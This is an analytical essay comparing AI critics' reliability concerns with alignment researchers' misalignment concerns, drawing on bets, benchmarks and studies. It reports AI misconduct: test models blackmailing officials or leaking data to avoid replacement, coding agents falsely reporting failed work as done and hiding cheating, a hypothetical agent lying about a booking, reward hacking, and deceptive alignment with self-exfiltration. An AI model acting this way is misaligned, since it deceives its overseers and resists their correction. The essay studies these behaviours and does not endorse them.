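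Two of the tasks are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to answer questions about plot and motives. AI must also write obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious fabrications, write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert user. It must master the basics of almost any new video game within hours and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify. The remaining three tasks are to produce Pulitzer-standard books, Oscar-standard screenplays and Nobel-standard scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

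Without the books, the screenplays and the discoveries there are only seven tasks, so Brundage cannot win unless AI manages at least one of those three. Marcus could win even if AI did everything else flawlessly, so a win for him would be little evidence about reliability. A win for Brundage would be much stronger evidence, because six of the tasks explicitly require reliability (no invented cases, no bugs, 20 proofs out of 20), and a system that failed at most two tasks overall would have to pass at least four of those six.

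On 2 September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of the bet's tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That now looks too low. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The puzzles are narrower than the bet's "almost any new video game", but they are close to what that task is about. Astra also put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could verify. The bet asks for 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all 20 correct, so one formalised proof does not settle that task, but it also makes Marcus's estimate look too low.

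The Riemann proof came two months after Marcus's count and is a candidate for the great discovery. But the judges would have to accept mathematics as science, and VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The closest thing to outside odds is an old forecast from January 2025, when 54 forecasters on Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. They also put the chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030 at 99%, so they evidently had little faith in the critique itself.

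In another public bet, made in March 2025, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be writing, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Litt conceded in August 2026. AI had not quite done it yet, but he expected it to very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explains that he had imagined a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. Litt ended up close to the restated critique, but it would be unfair to accuse him of moving the goalposts, because he admitted he had lost and described what had surprised him.

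### Critics who kept the earlier warning

Some critics never restated their warning. In June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, Domingos still knew of no case in which too much intelligence in an AI had caused damage, according to *Professor at the UWashington says that the biggest risk of artificial intelligence*. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna took an even more dismissive position in *The AI Con* (2025), treating "AI" as a marketing term and chatbots as machines that extrude plausible text. Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", and Alexander says his bet counts against the view it describes.

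Their account of what the systems can do has fared much worse than Marcus's or Mitchell's, though their complaints about how companies use AI may survive, since a firm can misuse a capable system too. They also make the charge of a general retreat harder to sustain. Moving the goalposts means changing one's own standard, but Bender, who calls a chatbot a text extruder, and Mitchell, who calls it brilliant but jagged, simply disagree with each other. From outside, their disagreement can look as if "the critics" keep changing their story.

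### What would prove the restated critique wrong

Even so, Alexander deserves an answer about what would change the critics' minds. Marcus has given one. In 2025 he found half a dozen clear failures of compositionality in ChatGPT in less than an hour, and he predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. If experts then have to search for weeks, he will have been wrong.

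It is a fair test of Marcus but not a very good test of reliability, because most users are not looking for failures. A system could keep miscounting the legs of a five-legged dog, for example, without ever misleading an accountant who uses it for work.

A better test would use work that people bring to the system, collected after its training ended so that the answers cannot have been in its training data. Before anyone checks the results, the users or the model would mark the answers that seem likely to be wrong. Suppose the model gives 10,000 answers and 200 are wrong. If 500 answers are marked and those include 190 of the errors, a user who checks only those 500 is left with 10 errors in the other 9,500, or about one in a thousand. It would then be false that users cannot tell when to rely on that model. If the next few releases gave the same result, the critique would no longer hold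 as a general claim about AI.

Marking 500 answers at random would catch about 10 of the 200 errors. If the users and the model did no better than that, Marcus's first prediction would have held up very well.

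## Whether critics and alignment researchers now share one concern

The restated critique would no longer apply to a model that passed this test, but alignment researchers would still ask what the model was trying to do, and whether it would behave the same way with more power and less supervision. Critics and alignment researchers therefore have different concerns, though both now complain about the same systems in much the same words, and both seem to be saying that AI systems are capable but people cannot trust them.

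### Marcus cites the alignment researchers

Much of the evidence that critics and alignment researchers now share a concern comes from Gary Marcus. In *LLMs*, a post of 22 June, Marcus (2025) called language models dishonest, unpredictable and potentially dangerous. "Unpredictable" is the critics' restated warning, but the other two descriptions could have come from an alignment researcher. Some of his evidence came from alignment researchers at Anthropic, who had put models from several developers into test scenarios where a model could avoid replacement, or reach its goal, only by acting against the organisation it worked for. In at least some cases, models from every developer did so, for example by blackmailing officials or leaking sensitive information to competitors. Anthropic had not seen this in real use, but it advised caution about giving models access to sensitive information with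 little supervision. Marcus called its conclusions "spot on".

In the same post, Marcus explains that language models don't really lie, because they have no intentions and only put words together to suit the context. He thinks Claude breaks its rules because it doesn't understand them. An alignment researcher would be more inclined to say that the model understood the rule and pursued its goal anyway. A company deciding whether to give a model access to its email can ignore this disagreement, since both explanations are reasons not to. The disagreement matters more for the remedy, because Marcus wants other kinds of AI that can follow instructions, whereas a model that understands its instructions and disregards them needs different training or closer supervision.

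In September 2026 Marcus called for a boycott of generative AI. He wrote that the trouble with current machines is that they are "too unreliable, and hence not worthy of our trust," not that they are too smart. He wants companies to stop building what he calls incorrigible AI, meaning AI that people cannot trust or, in what he calls the popular jargon, "align". So he treats "trust" and "align" as equivalent. He cites Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and a similar admission by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

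Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus disagrees on this point because he thinks humans are too scattered and resilient for machines to wipe out. He does fear lesser catastrophes, such as AI-designed pathogens, wars started by AI disinformation, and attacks on infrastructure.

Marcus borrows only half of the argument, and that half does not quite fit his purpose. If nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people, that is a reason not to build one, but it is weak evidence that today's models are erratic.

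His remedy also shows how a program can be reliable without being aligned. He wants developers to make determinism central, so that a program always gives the same output for the same input. He points out that no search engine or recommendation engine has ever broken into a website on its own. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that critics blame social media's recommendation engines for many of society's ills, though researchers still dispute this. If those critics are right, the harm comes from software that dependably does what a company built it to do, which is to keep people scrolling.

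### Greenblatt calls sloppy work misalignment

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of misaligned AI. His examples in Redwood's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) are surprisingly mundane. He had mostly been using Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one example, he asked an agent to run a script to set up some new computers. The script failed with error messages, but the agent reported that the task was done.

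Another time he wanted a program rewritten so that users could interrupt it partway through. The agent added new versions of most of the functions, left the program running on the old ones, and described this as an "additive approach" that kept everything compatible. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed.

Greenblatt also had several agents work on one problem in parallel and asked another to merge their approaches. One approach got its excellent score by blatantly cheating. The merging agent didn't flag this, so he wasted time tuning the mixture. When he asked that agent about cheating, it told him immediately.

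Greenblatt calls all this misalignment. He suspects that training rewarded work that looked finished when graders could not easily check it, and that the models learned a general habit of trying to appear successful. He does not think they have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging the work on purpose. Marcus could have used the same examples, in which a capable system does something useless, presents it confidently, and leaves the user to discover the problem later.

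Greenblatt also admits he often can't tell whether a failure is one of alignment or of ability. An agent given a hard task with complicated conditions will very often relax some of them, without always saying so. He thinks it partly fails to understand the conditions and partly doesn't check them, perhaps because training didn't penalize this. He extrapolates from current systems to a future he calls Slopolis, where even very capable AIs do poor work that looks good. He allows that this could be mostly a capability problem or mostly an alignment problem.

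He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would have shrunk greatly, or would at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to getting useful work out of the models, and about a 45% chance that it would have almost completely disappeared. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for the models of 2027 as his own tasks were for those of 2026. But he thinks similar misalignment will very likely persist where even human experts disagree about whether work is any good.

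The post describes one expert's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced. He gave them unusually hard jobs with little supervision, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behavior. His post is therefore weak evidence of how often models behave this way, but much better evidence of what an alignment researcher is now willing to call misalignment.

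Greenblatt and Marcus differ over the stakes, as Greenblatt has two concerns that Marcus's fears don't depend on. He expects people to hand safety research over to AI systems, probably in a great hurry. Such research is hard to check, so agents that make poor work look good could leave everyone believing that the next generation of systems is safe. He also worries that a stronger drive for apparent success could lead a much more capable system to take over, because controlling the people who judge its work might be the surest way to get good marks.

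### Three ways to define misalignment

Whether an unreliable system counts as misaligned depends a good deal on the definition. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several. The philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a goal misaligned if it is undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned only if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. Neither definition covers mistakes that don't stem from the system's goals. Three other approaches make it clearer whether unreliability counts as misalignment.

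Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Researchers now call this intent alignment. He repeated the definition on the podcast AXRP (2021) and described the stereotypical bad case as an AI that wants a future with a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

Whether an unreliable system counts as misaligned depends on what it was "trying" to do. A human assistant who misreads a timetable and books the wrong train was trying to help, so by this standard the assistant is aligned but unreliable. Most of the failures that Marcus collects, such as drawings of dogs with the wrong number of legs, would also count as unreliability. But nobody is sure what a language model is trying to do. If training has made it try to produce answers that people approve of, a convincing fabrication may achieve that aim,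 which would make it a case of misalignment.

OpenAI's researchers ran into this difficulty in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, an early model for writing programs. They found it unclear to what extent such a model has intentions, so they defined misalignment in terms they could measure. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B.

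"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" tested whether Codex would write worse code than it could when its prompt contained bugs. The paper gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples, which were correct in one condition and subtly faulty in another. The faulty examples came from a set of 30 problems with solutions written to contain bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and it was evidently able to write better code, because it did so after the correct ones. The test also required that the model be able to recognise a request for correct code, which the paper assumed a little extra training would teach it. An explicit instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little, and the gap between code written after correct examples and code written after buggy ones grew with the size of the model.

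One would expect this from a program that learned to continue text, since bad code tends to come with more bad code. The researchers also considered whether the bugs had disrupted the model so much that it temporarily could not write good code, which would make this a failure of robustness. They thought that unlikely, because Codex had learned from plenty of poor code and the bugs were of a common type.

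Other researchers took up the idea in a simpler form. According to *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023), a system is misaligned if it can do a task but chooses not to, but not if it fails through incompetence. Greenblatt's set-up agent is misaligned by this standard, because it turned out to know that the script had failed. An agent that drops a condition because it cannot understand it is only incompetent.

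The Codex test brings the two concerns very close together, perhaps too close. An inconsistent system can nearly always do better than it does. If a model has a 60% chance of answering any given yes-or-no question correctly, the majority answer from 101 independent runs of the same question will be right about 98% of the time. The model therefore had the ability to answer correctly, so on a literal reading of the test, every wrong answer is a case of misalignment. That seems a strange name for an error due to chance. OpenAI's researchers did not intend the test to be definitive, and it works best where something biases the model in a particular direction, as the buggy examples did.

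The last approach looks at how a system fails in unfamiliar situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests in a maze, for which it needed keys. Keys were scarce during training, so picking them up was always useful. In mazes full of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. It could still navigate well, so its ability had carried over to the new mazes, but the intended goal had not. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a failure of ability, such as repeatedly bumping into the walls.

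On this view, brittleness is mostly a failure of ability. When a picture of an elephant makes a vision program mislabel the sofa, the program is not using its skill for some other purpose. A failure of goal leaves the skill intact, and greater skill makes it worse, because an agent that wrongly pursues keys does so more effectively as it gets better at finding them. The restated critique tends to treat the two failures as one, which is understandable, since in both cases users see a system that worked yesterday and doesn't work today.

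It can be hard to tell a missing ability from a wrong aim, even in a very simple system. One could say that Marcus's 1998 number-copying networks lacked the ability to produce a final 1, or that they had learned to aim for "copy the number, but end with 0". Talk of aims adds nothing to the explanation of a network that small, though it might help explain an agent that plans over hundreds of steps.

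### A reliable system with the wrong goal

The best argument for treating the concerns as separate is that a system with the wrong goal can become more dangerous as it becomes more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton leave value alignment out of their measurements, and they themselves warn that an agent with high reliability scores may still be working towards something its user never wanted.

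Suppose an agent has an unwanted goal that takes a hundred steps to reach, such as copying itself to an outside server and covering its tracks. If it gets 99% of steps right and never fixes a mistake, it has about a 37% chance of success. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. Greater reliability improves the agent's chances on any task of this length, whether or not people want it done.

Reliability can also make the wrong goal harder to find. A system that misbehaves at random in 1% of runs has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 tests. A system that misbehaves only when it has real power, and can tell tests from real use, will pass every test, however many are run. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes the worry as a capable model developing its own objective during training and learning to act as if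 it were aligned to avoid correction. Such a model could score very well on the Princeton measures.

A reliable system with the wrong goal is not always the worse one, because people can work around a wrong goal if its effects appear early and consistently. Drivers who notice that a navigation app always sends them past one chain of petrol stations will soon allow for that, much as the user of tool A learned to redo every answer about a date.

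Many wrong goals also do little damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the known cases of agents exploiting flaws in their rewards are typically benign. In the most famous case, a boat in the video game CoastRunners circled endlessly, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The argument is convincing for powerful systems whose wrong goal stays hidden until correction is difficult, but it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build such a system.

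Alignment researchers need reliability too. An agent that follows its instructions in 999 runs out of 1,000 will violate them about a thousand times in a million runs, even if its intentions are usually good. Some of the Princeton measures are already useful to both critics and alignment researchers. One of them is the share of tasks in which an agent breaks no rule, such as a ban on unauthorised changes to a customer's booking. A violation counts the same whether the agent misunderstood the rule or ignored it.

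### A technology or an agent

Melanie Mitchell thinks the two concerns come from different views of AI. In The Yale Review she writes that if people think of AI as a new technological tool, governments might regulate its uses as they regulate medical devices or car designs. If people see it as an intelligent agent that may go "rogue", with a humanlike drive for power, they will want more aggressive measures. Her examples are limits on the computing power used for training and a demand for compelling evidence that a system will not deceive humans on its own.

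Mitchell seems to favor the first picture. She reports some scholars' view that language models are like the library, the printing press or the market, which give people access to what others have learned. She also writes that a language model has no desires or motivations that it generated itself. She partly blames the name "artificial intelligence" for making people think otherwise.

The contrast is too stark. Greenblatt calls his agents misaligned but does not attribute any drive for power to them. His explanation requires only training that rewards the appearance of success. Regulators of ordinary technology also have to worry about products that behave well only under test. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during the test. People designed that software to cheat, but an inspector who relied on the test results had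 the same problem as someone evaluating a deceptive model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats accidents and misalignment as separate risks. They write that a misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not match what somebody intended. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the risk may turn out to be zero and that research could show whether it is. The uncertainty is similar to that about the asteroid YR4. When astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the question.

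Their main reason is that organisations hand over control gradually. A system has to do well at less important decisions long before it gets to make important ones. If a robot has to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and steals them to save time, it will not be trusted with more important decisions. They accept that some deceptive behaviour has already appeared in leading models, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI.

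This argument fits poorly with the restated critique, which the same two authors helped to formulate. If AI systems fail without warning, and success at one task is poor evidence of success at a similar one, then a good record on small errands is also poor evidence that a system can handle large responsibilities. Gradual promotion weeds out systems that fail often and visibly, like the thieving robot. It is less effective against rare failures, and even less effective against a system that behaves differently once the stakes rise.

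Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer to this problem. They want the primary defences to lie outside the model, in secure infrastructure and human control over consequential decisions. These measures work even when no one knows why a model failed. For example, a cap on how much money an agent can transfer limits the damage from a blunder and from a theft equally well.

Some critics of AI have found much agreement with people who fear superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes AI that automates AI research and then rapidly outstrips human abilities. That July, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

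In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment for current systems. On the current path, they expect AIs to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss, and they want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that at the end of 2029 an AI may still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably. A footnote gives a hypothetical example of this unreliability that includes both a mistake and a lie. The agent gets distracted by something on the website, fails to book the flight, and then lies that it has booked it.

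They disagree mostly about the more distant future. The *AI 2027* group thinks alignment will be essential once AI can do virtually everything that top humans can, because they expect other methods of control to fail as systems become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those methods to keep helping. The *AI 2027* group also thinks flaws like the imaginary booking will plausibly be gone within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

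This stems from a disagreement about AI self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that this will make estimates of what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their own view, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, includes a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

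The agreement may also be less durable than it looks. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But OpenAI's models were proving open conjectures in mathematics by October 2026, more than two years earlier, which already puts that expectation in doubt. If progress continues at this rate, the period the two groups disagree about will begin sooner than either expected.

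### Who moved

The critics seem to have moved further than the alignment researchers. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, about a year after Pedro Domingos said that machines were too stupid. The paper is about accidents, and its main example is a cleaning robot. As *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* summarises it, the robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or satisfy the letter of its objective but not the spirit. Its owners might also be unable to check everything it does.

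*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) develops that last difficulty. If people check only for visible dirt, the robot is more likely to go wrong. Greenblatt makes much the same complaint about his coding agents, ten years after the 2016 paper. That paper also discusses what happens when a robot is in surroundings unlike those it trained in, which is a large part of what critics now call unreliability, and none of these problems requires a superintelligence.

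When Domingos dismissed the idea of AI turning on its makers, he was answering only part of the field. Other researchers were already working on the problem of machines taking instructions too literally, which he also complained about in 2018.

Alignment researchers' views have also changed, mainly in emphasis. At the beginning of 2025, Greenblatt thought there might be a lot of flagrant cheating in the future that would be easy to spot afterwards. He now thinks plausible but sloppy work is the more likely problem, which brings him closer to Marcus. He uses "misaligned" much more broadly than Christiano defines it, but the Codex researchers had already applied the word to buggy code in 2021.

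The people involved made their views public. Marcus put his charges in a headline, Greenblatt put his in a title, and Narayanan and Kapoor signed a public statement with their opponents. A change in vocabulary has attracted less notice. When Marcus says that nobody can align these systems, he means that they do not follow instructions dependably, while Greenblatt uses the same word for systems that have learned to look successful.

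The two concerns would lead to different conclusions about a model that made no visible mistakes for a year. That record would do much to reassure Marcus, who wants a pause only until reliability and trustworthiness can be ensured. It would not rule out Lurkville, one of Greenblatt's possible futures, in which AIs with long-term goals of their own are biding their time undetected. He points out that, from the outside, Lurkville would look just like the future in which everything has gone well.

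## How uneven capabilities are, and whether the gaps are closing

In 2023 a group of researchers tested how well professionals decide which jobs to give an AI system. The word "jagged" entered the debate through their experiment.

For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task unaided to measure their ability. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups: one without AI, one with access to GPT-4, and one with access to GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts.

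About half of the consultants did 18 product development tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as proposing a shoe for a neglected market and writing the press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers about 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average on the first task gained the most.

The others had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet and some staff interviews, and the spreadsheet was misleading to anyone who had not read the interviews closely. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who were also given the introduction to prompting.

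Both jobs look like ordinary consulting work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues described AI's abilities as a frontier that separates such jobs in ways that are hard to guess. But they picked the brand problem because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, so the result doesn't show how common such problems are. It is better evidence about people, because skilled professionals doing their own kind of work often failed to notice that the tool had stopped helping.

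### Errors at every level of difficulty

A cautious consultant might respond by giving AI only easy work. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in September 2024 by Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, tested whether that is safe. It compared about thirty models from three families: OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA models, and BLOOM, which an international group of researchers developed openly.

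The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and reorganised information. For each kind of task, the researchers had a measure of how hard a question is for people, such as the number of carried digits in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram.

They looked first at difficulty concordance, meaning whether a model fails where people would expect it to. The larger and more heavily trained models did better overall, and all the models tended to fail more on harder questions. But much of the improvement was on the hard questions, and the models still made errors at every level of difficulty.

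In the test of avoidance, older models often sidestepped questions, while newer ones nearly always answered, and many of the extra answers were wrong. People who checked the answers for the researchers accepted many of the wrong ones. To test prompt stability, the researchers asked each question in 15 wordings. Newer models were less sensitive to the wording, but it still affected their answers to some questions, including easy ones.

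The study stops at GPT-4, so its results describe a generation of models that few people would now choose. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, the same month the study came out. "Free of errors" is also a harsh standard, since people make mistakes on easy additions too. A user needs to know whether a model gets one easy question in 20 wrong or one in 20,000.

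### A detail that should not matter

The kiwi problem that Melanie Mitchell quotes comes from a test that did include o1-preview. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the steps to the answer. A solver who understood a problem should therefore have done equally well on every version.

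"GSM-Symbolic" tested 25 models on math problems rewritten with new names and numbers, and every model's score varied from one set of versions to the next. For one small model, the gap between its best and worst sets was about 15 percentage points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Most of the models also did better on the original problems than on the new versions, which suggests that the originals were in some models' training data. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, did almost as well on the new versions as on the originals.

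Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy far more. Accuracy fell by over 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, and even o1-preview declined significantly. In the kiwi problem, o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues then showed the models eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant details. Some models improved a lot, including some that had been among the weaker ones on the ordinary problems, while others hardly improved.

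Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models match patterns from their training data and don't really reason. They would not expect so much variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. This may overestimate schoolchildren, who also tend to use every number in a word problem because in most word problems every number matters.

Current chatbots get the kiwi problem right, but it has been public for two years, so their success is weak evidence of progress, as it is with Gary Marcus's published prompts. Anyone can run a better test by using the templates to write new problems with new irrelevant details and giving them to the models of 2026. If the models were as accurate with the details as without them, the weakness itself would be gone.

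### Where the gaps come from

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gives several reasons to expect gaps in AI's capabilities to last as it improves. The first is that some results are easier for a computer to check than others. In reinforcement learning, a program can easily reward a correct sum or working code, but it is much harder to write one that rewards a good plan for a child's summer, which involves choosing camps, reading reviews and fitting around friends' plans.

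Another reason is context. A programmer can give a model all the code for a project, because the code is already text. Toner contrasts the programmer with a colleague who manages the finances of a university research centre. That colleague has to know how to use several awkward web portals, which official guidance is out of date, and whom to phone for an exception. Much of this is not written down.

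Toner also points out that some AI systems face adversaries. Nobody is trying to trick the AI that a scientist uses in the lab, but people will try to trick an agent on the open web, and a military system has an enemy with strong reason to do the same. AI also lags in physical work. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others. Even the advice a senior colleague gives on a video call draws on decades of such tinkering.

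Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but argues that the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal in the meantime.

These reasons explain well why AI is better at programming than at event planning. Users can also roughly predict how well AI will do a task by asking whether it has a checkable answer and whether the necessary information is in writing. But these reasons don't explain why a model solves a word problem and then fails when somebody adds a remark about small kiwis. Studying a model whose training data is completely known helps explain such small gaps.

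Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, builds a system from scratch that plays the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid with one empty square.

1. Bhatia invents a language with 17 tokens, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. A "sentence" begins with 16 tokens that describe the board, then names the tile that moves at each step, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved.
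2. An ordinary program, the teacher, solves a million randomly scrambled boards and writes each solution as a sentence.
3. A small language model of the same type as ChatGPT's learns to predict the next token in these sentences. Predicting the next token now amounts to choosing the next move.
4. Bhatia tests it on 3,000 new boards. On 2,996 of them it makes exactly the teacher's moves. It solves two more by another route and fails on two. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are over ten trillion possible boards.
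5. Bhatia then gives it a board that is one move from finished. It makes a few pointless moves and then tries to move a tile that cannot move. It also fails on a board that is already solved, where it only had to produce a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

The second step explains this. A random board is almost always well scrambled, and the chance that it is 20 or fewer moves from the solution is about one in three million, so a million random boards will probably include none that easy. The training data contained the last move of the puzzle a million times, once at the end of every solution, but always after a long series of other moves, so no sentence in it began one move from the end.

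Bhatia's demonstration proves that a model can fail at easy cases simply because they are rare in its training data. But his model learned only this puzzle, whereas a chatbot learns from a huge variety of text and then goes through further training, so the demonstration doesn't show how many of a chatbot's gaps have this cause.

### Uneven is not the same as unpredictable

The puzzle model is about as uneven as a system can be, but its failures would not surprise anyone who knew how Bhatia chose the training boards. Tool A is also uneven and easy to predict, because it gets every question about dates wrong. A system with a 90% chance of success on every task is perfectly even, but nobody can predict which tasks it will fail.

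Critics tend to move from calling AI capabilities "jagged" to calling them "unpredictable" without comment. That follows only if people have no better way to predict where AI will fail than their own sense of what is hard. There is some evidence that a better way is possible.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to forecast failures from the question alone. Several of them had also worked on the Nature study. They wrote 18 scales for a question's demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or the length of the task. Most scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people. A further rating recorded how hard each answer is to guess.

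Fifteen models then answered the questions. For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical program, which they call an assessor, to identify which combinations of demands went with failure. The assessor then estimated the model's chance of success on questions left out of that training.

The usual measure of such forecasts is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the assessor gave a random question the model got right a better chance than a random question it got wrong, not the percentage of forecasts that were right. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The assessors' average scores, weighted toward the more accurate models, were 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on tasks that the researchers had held back from training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks that they had held back.

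The most accurate model in the study, OpenAI's o1, answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, so about 157 out of 1,000 answers were wrong. Its assessor scored 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks. If the assessor's scores follow the usual bell curves, a user who checks the 200 answers it rates riskiest will find about 87 of the errors, compared with about 31 from checking 200 at random. The other 800 answers will still contain about 70 errors, or one in every 11 answers.

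The forecasts are strong evidence against the claim that nobody can foresee the failures at all. But they are still far too weak for anyone to stop checking, which fits the more modest claim that nobody can yet foresee the failures well enough for important work.

The method also helps explain some of the failures. If a question demands level 4 on one scale and almost nothing on the others, it may look easy overall, but a model with an ability of only 2 on that scale will probably fail it. Some apparent jaggedness comes from using a single human idea of "difficulty" to measure tasks that differ in many ways.

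Two things limit how far this applies to current models. The assessors lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks when forecasting for reasoning models like o1, the kind people now use for hard work. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that their questions covered too few combinations of demands and too few really difficult ones. An assessor also needs thousands of graded answers from the model it forecasts, so someone has to repeat the work for each new release. A model's own stated confidence would be easier to get, but it isn't a reliable warning.

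### From 2.5% to 41.3%

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that gaps are closing in paid work. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields from architecture to audio production. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three reviewers decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

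The best agent's 2.5% in October 2025 came to about six projects. The successes were mostly in audio and image work, written reports, and code for interactive charts. The failures included empty files, an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model's successor, or about 99 of 240 projects.

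Part of the early rise came from more generous test conditions. The original tests allowed an agent to spend at most $30 on a project, according to Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety added the second agent because agents tend to overrate their own work. The gain is real, since a client could use the same set-up, but it isn't due to the model alone.

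The rise in the average does not prove that capabilities are becoming more even, because two systems with the same average, whether 41% or 80%, can have very different patterns of failure.

An agent that fails at almost everything performs fairly evenly, so a rise from near zero leaves room for more unevenness. If the average success rate across kinds of project is *a*, the standard deviation between their success rates can be at most √(a(1 − a)). That limit is about 16 percentage points when the average is 2.5% and about 49 when it is 41.3%.

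In October 2025, a client who knew only the agent's average score could assume it would fail and be right 97.5% of the time. With Fable 5.2, the same assumption is right only 58.7% of the time. The tool has become far more useful but, for this client, harder to predict. Prediction should get easier again as scores rise well above 50%, because a client who assumes success will then usually be right.

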